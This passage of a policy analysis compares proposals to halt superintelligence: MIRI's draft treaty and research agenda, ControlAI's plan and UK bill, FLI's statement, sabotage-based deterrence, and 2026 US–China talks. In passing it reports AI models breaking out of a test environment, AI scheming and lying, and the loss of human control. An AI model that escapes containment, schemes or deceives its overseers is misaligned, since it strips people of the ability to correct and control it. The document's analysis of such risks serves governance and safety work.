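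GUARD resembles Baruch's authority, since both put the most dangerous work under international control. ControlAI would face the same argument about which country hands over its advantage first. MIRI's draft avoids one cause of the 1946 failure by letting both rivals keep a veto, but this makes its enforcement weaker. The rivals are also more evenly matched than in 1946, when only one country had the bomb. Nobody has superintelligence today and the leading countries are months apart, so they could stop at the same time without either giving up a weapon.

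Leading powers have sometimes agreed to give up weapons they already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required Washington and Moscow to each phase out more than 4,000 nuclear warheads. These agreements show that such sacrifices are politically possible, but not that a ban on superintelligence would hold. Scher and colleagues make the same distinction about all their precedents.

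### The costs MIRI accepts

Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up useful AI, end the US lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk leaking secrets through inspections, but they think an AI race would be worse.

American readers may find the loss of the lead the hardest of these to accept. But the US would be giving up a lead of only about six months in exchange for a verified halt in China. That exchange is worth making if superintelligence would probably escape control, but not if six months is enough for the US to build it first and keep it under control.

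The lack of political will is a problem for any treaty. The team answers that leaders would act if they understood the risk. This may be true, but leaders could also believe in the danger and conclude that they must build superintelligence before anyone else does. In the game above, they have a reason to do so when the risk is 10%.

Critics also fear that the treaty would help authoritarian governments. The team replies that superintelligence would concentrate power far more. This reply assumes that somebody can control a superintelligence, which weakens it, because the team considers control unlikely. The argument is more persuasive for people who are optimistic about control, since they can't easily dismiss the danger of extinction and also ignore the power a controlled superintelligence would give its owner.

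The team suggests containing abuse by restricting what officials may do, making their work transparent and requiring several countries to agree. But a council of only the Chinese and American governments would offer little protection to citizens of other countries, or to their own citizens when both governments want the same power. A larger council would spread power more widely but add vetoes, making it harder to tighten limits on AI as algorithms improved.

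The treaty might also break down over time. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders could one day have to choose between accepting the risk that a secret project succeeds and taking the risk of ending the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. Leaders are more likely to face that choice if the halt is long and inspections are imperfect.

### Deterrence through sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think countries can prevent a bid for dominance without a treaty. They call their strategy Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country came close to building a superintelligence that could dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, first through covert interference and cyberattacks and then, if those failed, by bombing the data centres. They argue that countries would expect this response and so would not try to gain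 dominance.

Sabotage has the practical advantage of requiring no signed agreement. In the game, it is the response that verification needs in order to work. But a country still has to notice a rival's project in time, without inspectors or declared sites, and decide by itself when the rival has gone too far. Ordinary AI progress has no obvious line that both sides would recognise, so one country could attack what the other considered normal business.

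MIRI's treaty relies on a similar threat as a last resort. But it sets limits in advance and lets inspectors check compliance, so countries would have fewer reasons to attack by mistake. If no treaty is possible, deterrence may be the only option left, and agreed warning lines and emergency contacts would make it less dangerous.

### A slowdown to 2040

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, would let AI development continue, but much more slowly, under a US–Chinese deal. In its scenario *AI 2040*, which it offers as a recommendation and not a prediction, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios reports that the plan, known as Plan A, calls for a "verified slowdown" within a deal between all major powers.

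In *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, Buteau writes that companies would do their AI research in the open, and that many companies and countries would catch up with the leaders. The plan relies on controlling large data centres and scarce chips so that no country can suddenly turn a computing cluster into a superintelligence project. The world would still change very quickly. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's leader, told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers". Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with him, say that only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s.

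Governments might find this easier to accept than MIRI's halt, because they would keep most of the economic benefits. Having many countries near the frontier would also reduce the reward for cheating. In the game, discovery alone can't deter a cheater with a 75% chance of winning, but it can deter one whose rivals can catch up quickly.

Letting everybody's AI keep improving also makes Plan A riskier. A country that breaks the deal would start closer to superintelligence and have better AI to help with its research, so the others would have less time to react. Under MIRI's halt, a cheater would have further to go, which gives inspectors more time. Plan A therefore needs faster and more reliable verification in the 2030s than MIRI's halt would need in its first years. Plan A makes sense mainly if alignment research can keep up with AI that is still improving, which MIRI's team doubts.

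### Diplomacy in 2026

None of these agreements was under negotiation in late 2026, but American and Chinese leaders had begun to discuss the subject. The Trump administration uses "superintelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general, which makes the talks sound more ambitious than they were.

On 24 September, the day Xi Jinping visited the White House, Donald Trump said that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Xi used the visit to urge safeguards (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). The two governments nevertheless agreed on an AI safety channel, and the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

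A few days later, Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". It is voluntary, covers only American companies and doesn't limit what they may build, so it would give China no assurance that the US was holding back.

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 16 November the US announced tighter restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports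 that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later and agreed on "minimum guardrails", though Trump said they hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant.

That same day, Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, but that it had some "bad elements" that needed careful management. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's calls for international cooperation and open-source AI. Xi's position only partly helps the plans. He is more willing to discuss global rules, but a treaty cannot recall powerful models after China releases them openly.

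Back in Washington, Trump promised "joint guardrails" with Xi but gave no details or date, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it.

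These steps cover parts of the first two stages in MIRI's sequence, which include promises about military AI and direct lines between officials. The two governments hadn't agreed to track chips together, exchange yearly reports on their leading systems or warn each other before large training runs. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

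## MIRI's research agenda for a halt, and what would end one

Researchers can prepare for a halt even though nobody is negotiating one. In May 2025, six months before MIRI's team published its draft treaty, Barnett and Scher listed about 400 research questions on how to avoid an AI catastrophe. Their agenda concentrates on the "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop AI development on demand, and on the halt it would make possible.

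### Four scenarios

The agenda groups its questions under four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. In Off Switch and Halt, countries build the capacity to stop AI development and eventually use it. In US National Project, the American government takes charge of AI development, keeps the technology from its rivals, and tries to build a superintelligence that would give it lasting dominance. Light-Touch is roughly today's situation, with private companies racing and governments mostly leaving them alone. Threat of Sabotage is similar to the deterrence strategy of Hendrycks and colleagues.

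Barnett and Scher rate each scenario on four risks. One is "lock-in", in which the world gets stuck with something harmful, such as a permanent global dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

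The halt does at least as well as every alternative in every column, which helps explain why MIRI favours it. But the ratings are MIRI's own judgements, and they seem to describe a halt that works. An attempt that failed could leave countries racing in secret. The agenda lists "difficult to implement" among the halt's drawbacks, but this doesn't affect the ratings. Someone who gave a halt a 5% chance of happening might reasonably prefer to make a likelier scenario less dangerous. The agenda includes research questions for that too, although it calls the other three strategies reckless.

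An appendix lists the assumptions that readers are most likely to dispute. The main ones are:

- A long international halt is politically and technically feasible.
- Alignment is a hard technical problem.
- AI will go from about human level to superhuman in less than a decade.
- Defences will often fail against AI-assisted attacks, especially with biological weapons.
- A Chinese superintelligence would be about as bad as an American one, because either would probably be misaligned.
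- The United States might use advanced AI to seek dominance, and China might threaten war in response.

The second assumption matters most. If alignment turned out to be easy, the risk of losing control would fall in every scenario, and which country won the race would matter a great deal. The National Project would still rate badly on war and lock-in, so someone optimistic about alignment could still prefer a halt. If defences could keep up with attacks, Light-Touch would look much better. The appendix gives no probabilities for any of this, so readers can't tell how much doubt would change the authors' minds.

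### Designing the Off Switch

One of the first questions is whether the US president could halt AI development tomorrow, and under what legal powers. A useful answer would be a legal memo that reviews the relevant statutes and estimates how long an order under each would survive in court. The memo would also matter for Aguirre's plan, which starts with a request from the executive branch and has no obvious next step if a company refuses.

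Barnett and Scher also ask what the smallest useful Off Switch would be, perhaps one that worked only inside the United States. An answer would be a design that includes a chain of command and rules for weighing false alarms against acting too late. Third, they ask how far AI can spread before an Off Switch becomes impossible. They suggest that before a model's release, a government could test whether the world could still stop AI development if anyone could download the model.

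The design work is the most advanced. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) outlines the main technical measures for a coordinated halt and discusses which dangerous activities each could help restrict. The draft treaty then added institutions and legal text for an international version. The legal question is much less advanced. Mark and Scher's work on the First Amendment covers part of it, but deals with restrictions on research, not an emergency stop.

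Barnett and Scher think the hardest problem is getting decision makers to agree to any of this. Campaigners like ControlAI are better placed than researchers to work on that.

### Emergencies and warning shots

A halt might begin with an emergency, such as an AI that copies itself out of its developer's computers. The agenda's questions include how the world would shut down such a system, what a company should do when it catches its AI scheming, and which events would convince which officials that the danger was real.

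The answer to the first would be an emergency plan that governments and companies had rehearsed. It might borrow methods security teams use against computer worms, require cloud companies to know their customers, and provide several independent ways to switch off a data centre. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, so the problem is no longer hypothetical.

*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, which MIRI's team published in August 2026, answers the third question in detail. It sets out eight criteria for an event that would lead to effective action against superintelligence. The event has to be likely, early enough to leave time for a response, shocking, sudden and unexpected. People have to blame AI for it and turn against further AI development as a result. A suitable policy also has to be ready.

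An AI-assisted pandemic would be shocking, but investigators might never prove that AI was involved, since they still disagree about where COVID-19 came from. Governments might also respond by funding more AI for medicine. COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, yet the post notes that countries have done surprisingly little to prepare for another pandemic. A cyberattack on water or power supplies has similar problems. One disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, and by August nobody had confirmed whether the attackers used AI.

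The July breakout does better on some of these criteria. OpenAI said its models were responsible, and MIRI's treaty was already available as a response. But the models compromised a company most people have never heard of, so the public had little reason to be shocked. Bills in Congress and a voluntary accord followed, but there was no halt.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a more hopeful scenario in which countries delete every copy of a dangerous system, recognise it as a sign of worse to come, and agree to limit training. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, argues that this may well not happen, because a superintelligence wouldn't make a clumsy mistake that people could survive. Any warning would therefore come from a much weaker AI, and companies could say the lesson was to build better defensive AI quickly.

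This is a good reason not to wait for a disaster, and also a reason to have plans ready in case one comes. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* says almost no one is working on such plans.

### The short pause

Once the immediate danger was over, governments would need a pause of months or years to set up a more durable arrangement. Barnett and Scher ask which chips would need monitoring, how inspectors could tell that a known data centre wasn't training a dangerous model, and how long a cheating country would need to build its own AI chips. The answers would be a size threshold, a tested inspection kit, and estimates for particular countries.

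Researchers have made the most progress on this part of the agenda. Much of the work on chips described earlier answers its questions, including the treaty's schedule for locating clusters, Rahman's simulation of training across many sites, and Barnett's study of how much compute researchers need to discover better algorithms. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's blog lists several more projects from 2026. A July project investigates limiting the connections between chips as a way to verify that they aren't training a model. A June project looks at trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that could let inspectors check a computation without seeing private data. A May survey covers side channels, the ways information can leak from a data centre through signals such as power use, and how to block them in existing buildings. These are all studies, and inspectors would still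 need equipment that had withstood determined attempts to fool it.

The question about secret chip-making, which is partly economic, has had less attention. Barnett and Scher wonder how fast TSMC could expand if a government offered it a trillion-dollar contract, since the company may be growing slowly because it is cautious with its own money. A government willing to pay that much might be able to cheat faster than we would expect from current production figures.

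Developers need to protect their models' weights from foreign spies, because a stolen model would give another country a head start. But security strong enough to keep spies out also prevents rivals from checking what a project is doing, which makes inspections more important.

### The long moratorium

Barnett and Scher leave most questions about the final stage for later, when many more people would presumably be working on them. But they ask how a halt could survive a change of government, and say it would have to be stronger than the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which the United States left in 2018. They also ask when countries could safely allow a single, closely monitored AGI project to continue, and whether there are other ways to make humanity more capable first, such as improving human intelligence or emulating a brain on a computer.

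Little has appeared on these since. Scher's 2026 catalogue of ways to detect banned research would help with a long halt. The treaty lists a few conditions for lifting the restrictions.

Researchers can safely postpone the question about emulating brains, but not the one about changes of government, because negotiators have to agree on withdrawal terms before anyone signs.

### Who could answer the remaining questions

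The agenda marks some questions as best suited to people inside the US government or AI companies, and others as too vague or too early to study. Its authors say that institutional design is not their area of expertise. The team's blog has no post devoted to any of the following questions:

| Question | Skills or access needed |
|---|---|
| Could the US president halt AI development tomorrow? | Lawyers who know emergency and national security powers |
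| How would countries jointly shut down an escaped AI? | Cybersecurity agencies, cloud companies and joint exercises |
| How could rivals defuse a dispute over a suspected violation? | Officials with existing private contacts abroad |
| How fast could a country make AI chips in secret? | Chip engineers and intelligence on factories |
| What would make a halt outlast a change of government? | Treaty lawyers and political scientists |

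Most of this work needs people who don't usually work on AI safety, but technical researchers are also in short supply. 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* says that governance work badly lacks people with quantitative backgrounds, and that even modest technical credentials can be valuable. MIRI ran a fellowship for such people in summer 2026, but *Recommendations for People Getting into Technical AI Governance Research* says MIRI has no plans to run another soon. MIRI published its reading lists instead.

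### What would end a ban

The plans say much more about starting a ban than about ending one.

| Plan or statement | Condition | Who would decide | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | "Broad scientific consensus" on safety and control, and "strong public buy-in" | Nobody named | None given |
| *A Narrow Path* | A mature science of intelligence, which would permit transformative AI but not superintelligence | Presumably the international bodies | Predicting a system's abilities and limits before building it |
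| *Keep the Future Human* | Strong or provable safety guarantees, and a global dialogue | The international agency and its members | A probability of harm, with a reason to believe it |
| MIRI's agenda and treaty | "Justified confidence" that development won't cause a catastrophe | Presumably the Executive Council, at first the US and China | A record of solved alignment problems, plus expert consensus |

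The Statement's first condition depends on what counts as a consensus. In the 2023 survey cited earlier, 62% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10%. A company could describe that as majority support for going ahead. If consensus meant that nine out of ten experts put the risk below 1%, the field would be very far from it. Somebody would also have to decide who counts as an expert, and whether to include people whose employers want to build superintelligence. The meeting behind Casper and Mindermann's document produced shared research priorities, but agreeing on what to study is much easier than agreeing that a superintelligence is safe.

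Public buy-in is easier to measure, through polls or referendums, but harder to define. Americans could vote in favour while most of the world objected, even though everyone would share the risk.

Aguirre's test is the most precise. *Keep the Future Human* defines a guarantee as a number for the probability of something happening and a reason to believe that number, as engineers provide in other safety-critical fields. For many machines the reason is experience. If a failure has probability *p* in each year of operation, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* years is:

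(1 − p)^n

If the risk of catastrophe is *p* per year, the chance of seeing none in *n* years falls below 5% when *n* reaches about 3/*p*. To show by experience alone that the risk was below one in a million per year, testers would need about three million years of operation without a catastrophe. Running three million copies for a year wouldn't be enough, because the copies would share the same flaws, and a system might behave well until it had a real chance to take over.

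The reason would therefore have to come largely from theory, so Aguirre's wording matters. The essay's appendix on international enforcement suggests that the agency could raise its limit once there are "provable safety guarantees", while the closing passage asks only for "strong safety guarantees" and a meaningful global dialogue. A regulator might one day accept a strong guarantee based on several kinds of evidence, but a proof would need a mathematical description of both the system and the harm it must avoid, and may never be possible for a general AI acting in the real world.

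MIRI's conditions for ending a halt are broader. Scher and colleagues suggest they may include an alignment field with years of success, a consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored project to build superintelligence. Leaders could add other conditions, such as dealing with unemployment or the concentration of power.

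Researchers would build their record on weaker systems, but Scher and colleagues expect much tougher problems to appear only at levels of capability where people couldn't recover from a failure. A good record could justify raising the limits slightly, and if researchers correctly predicted how the next system would behave, that could justify raising them slightly again. But at some point the next system would be able to defeat its makers, and no record could show how it would behave then.

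ControlAI avoids this last problem by never permitting superintelligence. It still has to decide when its new science is good enough for transformative AI, but scientists could at least check their predictions of a tool's abilities by building the tool.

### How long alignment might take

Nobody has a good estimate of how long a halt would need to last. Barnett and Scher say that reaching justified confidence will probably take "years or decades of focused effort", and that the halt should last as long as necessary, even centuries. They also say the field lacks even a theoretical roadmap. Without one, no one can measure how much of the work is finished.

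OpenAI was much more optimistic in 2023, when it gave its Superalignment team four years to solve the core technical problems, partly by automating the research. It disbanded the team the following year. MIRI has existed for more than twenty years and worked mainly on alignment for most of them. MIRI's *Research* says the organization changed direction in 2024 because its own work and the wider field's had gone too slowly. That account is useful evidence of the difficulty, but MIRI's early work was quite mathematical and doesn't show how fast a large, well-funded field could study today's models.

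Scher and colleagues give no forecast either, and treat the uncertainty as a reason to prepare for a long halt.

### Arguments against a long halt

Safety researchers may need the most advanced models. The loophole-seeking and lying that worry Scher and colleagues are especially common in reasoning models, and developers had hardly any of these to study before late 2024. If the world had halted in 2023, researchers might have missed some of this behavior.

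Researchers still have plenty of unsolved problems to work on in the models they already have. Some problems also show up early, and Barnett and Scher cite a 2018 collection of AI misbehaviour that predates modern chatbots. The objection that researchers need newer models to study is therefore fairly weak for the first few years of a halt. It gets stronger as they run out of things to learn from old models, when a single monitored project might be worth the risk.

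Another worry is that chips and ideas would pile up during a halt and cause a sudden jump when it ended. The rates used earlier allow a rough estimate of the jump. Normally, a dollar buys about 4.1 times as much effective compute each year. If efficiency grew by 50% a year during a halt, as Rahman assumes, and chips kept improving as before, a dollar would buy 2.1 times as much each year. After ten years, it would buy about 1,300 times as much as at the start, which is about five years of ordinary progress arriving at once. If efficiency grew by only 12% a year, the jump would be about three years' worth. MIRI's ban on research into better chips would reduce both figures.

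An international body could avoid the jump by raising its limits slowly. The danger therefore comes mainly from a halt that collapses, because nobody would control the pace and every country would have a reason to hurry. Barnett and Scher suggest that cheating might get harder over time if the easy ideas run out or illegal projects can't get what they need. Dismantling the chip supply chain would also reduce the number of chips that accumulate during a halt, but at a much higher cost.

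A halt would also delay the benefits of AI. Even with existing and specialised models still allowed, people might wait decades for cures that a safe superintelligence could find quickly. Suppose, very generously, that it would end all deaths as soon as it arrived. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.7% of everyone alive. Counting only people alive today, removing a 10% risk of extinction would be worth about 14 years of delay, and halving that risk would be worth about seven.

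This is a problem for the claim that even a 10% risk justifies a decades-long halt. Its supporters can reply that superintelligence wouldn't end all deaths, that extinction would also prevent every future generation from living, or that the risk is well above 10%. On the same assumptions, removing a 50% risk would justify a halt of nearly 70 years. But they need at least one of these arguments, and people who accept the 10% figure and care mostly about those alive now could reasonably prefer a much shorter pause.

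A temporary ban may become permanent. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. Officials who lifted an AI ban would be blamed if a disaster followed, but few people would blame them for keeping the ban and delaying cures that nobody had discovered yet. The conditions for lifting the ban are also vague enough that a cautious government could always ask for more evidence.

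Scher and colleagues answer that leaders could always end the halt early. Under their draft, though, the United States and China would both have to agree to relax the limits. A country that expected to lose the next race could refuse for that reason alone, even after researchers had solved alignment. With an expiry date, either country could instead end the halt by refusing to renew it. Leaving the halt open-ended, as MIRI does, makes sense if ending it too early could kill everyone and ending it too late would mainly cause delay.

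## Blueprints or campaign documents

The groups behind these plans want governments to adopt them and want to change people's minds, and a text that serves one purpose well can serve the other badly. In November 2026, the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, voted 7–0 to ban superintelligence, and the mayor, Kerry Thomson, announced that she would veto the ban. According to Indiana Public Media's *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance* (2026), she said the ordinance didn't specify how the city would identify violations, what authority it had over them or what enforcement would require, and she worried that the city might have to monitor private digital activity. Dave Rollo, who wrote the ordinance, conceded that the city couldn't enforce it for now, but hoped it would prompt other cities to act.

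Rollo got national attention, although some of it was mockery. Thomson's questions apply just as well to the bigger plans.

### Six things an official would need

A plan that a government could carry out needs at least:

- Defined terms, so that officials can tell what the plan forbids.
- A named authority with the job of enforcing it.
- Legal text that a parliament could pass or states could sign.
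- Costs, including who would pay them.
- A trigger, meaning a date, event or finding that starts each stage.
- A response to failure, for when somebody cheats, a country refuses to join or a measure doesn't work.

| Test | *A Narrow Path* | *Keep the Future Human* | MIRI's agreement | 2025 Statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined terms | Partly: no measure of "human level" | Mostly: detailed compute rules, some loose words | Mostly: exact chip and compute limits, open research boundary | Barely: no test for "consensus" or "buy-in" |
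| Named authority | Yes: regulators, an inspectorate and a joint laboratory | Partly: an unspecified US agency and a new international one | Yes: a council and a technical body | No |
| Legal text | No, though ControlAI later drafted bills | No, only outlines | Yes: a draft treaty | No |
| Costs | Partly: company fees could fund the regulator | No | Partly: a list of sacrifices and a few prices | No |
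| Trigger | Partly: Phase 0 starts at once, later phases have no test | Partly: one deadline, and a condition for ending the US pause | Partly: deadlines once in force, none before | No |
| Response to failure | Partly: shutdowns and criminal charges | Partly: the US can lift its pause, and the agency can lower limits | Yes, but weak against the US or China | No |

MIRI's agreement does best, as it should, since its drafters wanted a text ready for negotiators. Costs are the biggest gap in all four. A finance ministry couldn't use any of them to estimate what it would spend on inspectors or how much tax revenue it would lose from AI companies.

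Passing this test doesn't mean a plan would work. MIRI's draft sets an exact limit on unmonitored chips, but about 17 clusters just under that limit could exceed its training cap in six months. The test is also a little unfair to the Statement on Superintelligence, because the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote it for people to sign.

### One sentence, many signatures

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) released the Statement, a single sentence calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely and control it, and "strong public buy-in". More than 15,000 people had signed by that evening. FLI's newsletter from about ten days later, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, gives the total as "almost 65,000"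 in its text.

The signatories were unusually varied. They included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, Steve Bannon, evangelical leaders, the Pope's adviser on AI, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed.

They didn't all want the same thing. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a press release that FLI's website dates to the following March, collects their comments. The actor Stephen Fry said there was "simply no need" for superintelligence. Bengio talked about what scientists must work out to "safely advance" towards it. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, said that experts "want to ban it", while the computer scientist Stuart Russell said the proposal was "not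 a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures.

The Statement names no mechanism, so a lawmaker who agreed with every word would still not know whether to license companies, count chips or negotiate with China. The defence of this omission is that a broad coalition needs a short text. Bannon and Rice can agree that superintelligence is dangerous, but they would probably not agree on a new federal regulator, and even fewer people would accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres. FLI could have included a mechanism, because its executive director, Aguirre, had published a detailed plan seven months earlier.

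The statement was deliberately brief, which was sensible for collecting signatures. But anyone who later cites the signatures in support of MIRI's treaty, or even Aguirre's plan, can't assume that the signatories would agree. Russell's reading of the statement is compatible with a strict licensing system and no ban.

FLI's poll has a similar problem. It found that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% supported robust regulation, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. The press release links to the full results but doesn't give the sample size or the wording of the questions. The wording matters a lot because many people at AI companies, who expect to make superintelligence safe, would also say that nobody should build it until it is safe.

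Tegmark claimed, based on the poll, that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure seems to be everyone except the 5% who liked the status quo, so it probably includes people who had no opinion or wanted only light rules. The 64% is a better guide to support for the Statement, but it doesn't show how voters would feel about prison sentences for AI developers or losing products they use.

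### Briefing lawmakers one at a time

ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan relies on persuading particular people rather than collecting signatures from the public. ControlAI's staff contact lawmakers, who have usually never heard of them, brief them on the risk of extinction, and ask them to support a public statement. They later ask the lawmakers who support it to speak in debates or propose laws. ControlAI invites anyone to do the same in their own country. It also gives the public tools for writing to their representatives and works with video makers.

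Most of the figures on how well this works come from ControlAI itself. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026) lists more than 160,000 messages to British and American lawmakers from over 30,000 people, and 14 videos with creators who have a combined total of more than 20 million subscribers. It also attributes a series of hearings in the Canadian parliament, where Miotti, Aguirre, Tegmark and MIRI's Malo Bourgon testified, to ControlAI's work.

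The fullest account of the British campaign is *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a forum post by lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to a group that ControlAI staff helped to found, and they declare the conflict of interest. By their count, which relies on ControlAI's data, about three full-time staff held more than 160 meetings and won 125 supporters between December 2024 and May 2026. Among the politicians they met who weren't already supporters, nearly half signed afterwards.

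Of the 125 legislators, 93 sat in Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. The Westminster group was split almost evenly between the two houses, so it included roughly 46 of the 650 MPs, or 7%. lgonza compares ControlAI's campaign with the Big Ask, which Friends of the Earth launched in 2005 to get a climate law. The Big Ask persuaded 412 MPs to sign a parliamentary motion, and the Climate Change Act followed in 2008. It had far more staff and a much better-known cause, so ControlAI has done well for its size, but ControlAI still has far less support than the Big Ask had when it persuaded the government to act.

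Growth in the number of supporters may also have slowed, or the count may not have been updated. In July 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still gave the figure as more than 125, and so did Sobel, the Labour MP behind ControlAI's bill, when he wrote in support of the bill.

These lawmakers signed a statement that is milder than the plan behind it. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and asks Britain to introduce "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", but it doesn't ask for a ban. Luciana Berger, who leads the campaign in the House of Lords, told Ahmed that success would include serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities. Signing the statement therefore doesn't make her 125 colleagues supporters of *A Narrow Path*.

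A letter in September 2026 was a harder test of support because it asked the prime minister to back a ban. Stan reports that more than 70 MPs and peers signed, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. If they were mostly the same people as the 93, about three-quarters of ControlAI's Westminster supporters were willing to go from regulation to prohibition, which is quite impressive for an idea with so little history in parliament.

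### Debates and bills by December 2026

ControlAI says its work led to two debates in the House of Lords. In the Commons, the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake, one of its listed supporters, was due to lead a debate on regulating advanced AI on 19 November 2026. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes it as the first on that subject in the Commons chamber. MPs had already discussed AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second debating room, in December 2025. *One year of PauseAI UK* says that PauseAI UK, another campaign group, proposed that debate and drafted some of the speeches, so not all of the parliamentary interest is due to ControlAI.

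Sobel introduced the bill to ban superintelligence on 8 September under a rule that gives a backbencher a few minutes to propose a law. He called it the first bill in any G7 parliament to seek such a ban, according to the Turkish news page Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*. The government won't support it but is "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading for 13 November, and it was not expected to get much further, according to Mondaq.

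Ministers decide which bills get enough parliamentary time to pass, and they hear much more from the AI industry than from ControlAI. lgonza found records of at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with companies and their allies over about 15 months, and about one with ControlAI. The comparison isn't quite fair, because ControlAI chose to concentrate on backbenchers. The backbenchers it has won over can start debates but can't pass a bill by themselves.

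Sobel also proposed a more modest measure in March 2026, co-sponsored by 11 MPs. His amendment to a cybersecurity bill would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. It passes more of the six tests than *A Narrow Path* because it has legal text, a named authority and a trigger (a reasonable likelihood of severe harm to infrastructure, national security or human life). The government rejected the idea. According to Mondaq, the Cabinet Office told the BBC that Britain can't "simply turn AI off", and that blocking access wouldn't stop people from developing or misusing AI elsewhere. The second objection would apply to any national ban. Miotti agrees with it, and told reporters that only international agreements can deal with superintelligence built in another country.

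In the United States, ControlAI advised on the Sanders–Casar bill. By late 2026 both versions were in committee, and they will lapse when the new Congress meets in January unless the current one passes them first. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the sponsors, wants a pause and a ban at the top of the Democrats' agenda, The Standard reports. Her party will have enough seats to hold hearings and perhaps pass a bill in the House. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts its new majorities at 259–173 or better in the House and 56–44 in the Senate. However, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and the president could veto this one.

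### What the British bill adds to the plan

Drafting a bill has improved ControlAI's ideas. Its *UK ASI Draft Bill* is much more precise than *A Narrow Path*. The bill says that Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, helped to write it.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would make it a crime to develop superintelligence, whether deliberately or recklessly. Individuals could get life in prison. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court would normally have to order its models destroyed. Ministers would have to treat four abilities as precursors: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. Developers would have to take precautions against improving a model's abilities in these areas.

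The bill would also forbid automated AI research, with the same maximum penalties. *A Narrow Path* forbade AI from having a "major" role in improving AI, which led to the argument about found systems. The bill has a better test, which applies when an AI determines or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the research, and no person has specified or approved these before each important stage. An AI could write most of a company's code, as long as people approved the direction of the work in advance.

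This creates a new loophole, because a company could let its AI plan the research and pay somebody to click "approve" at every stage. The bill's clause on dangerous abilities requires courts to ignore human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory". The clause on automated research has no such wording, but it would be easy to add.

The bill also has smaller drafting errors. For example, the penalty for ignoring the required precautions refers to subsection 13(7), which covers a minister's duty to review an assessment, instead of 13(9), which contains the offence. Parliamentary clerks could fix this quickly, but they could only find it because the plan includes legal text. The bill leaves ministers to set most of the difficult numbers, such as how much computing power a customer can use before a provider has to report it.

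### Two small tests of *A Narrow Path*

Soon after *A Narrow Path* came out, a reader checked four claims in its introduction against their footnotes and posted the results online. Two of them failed:

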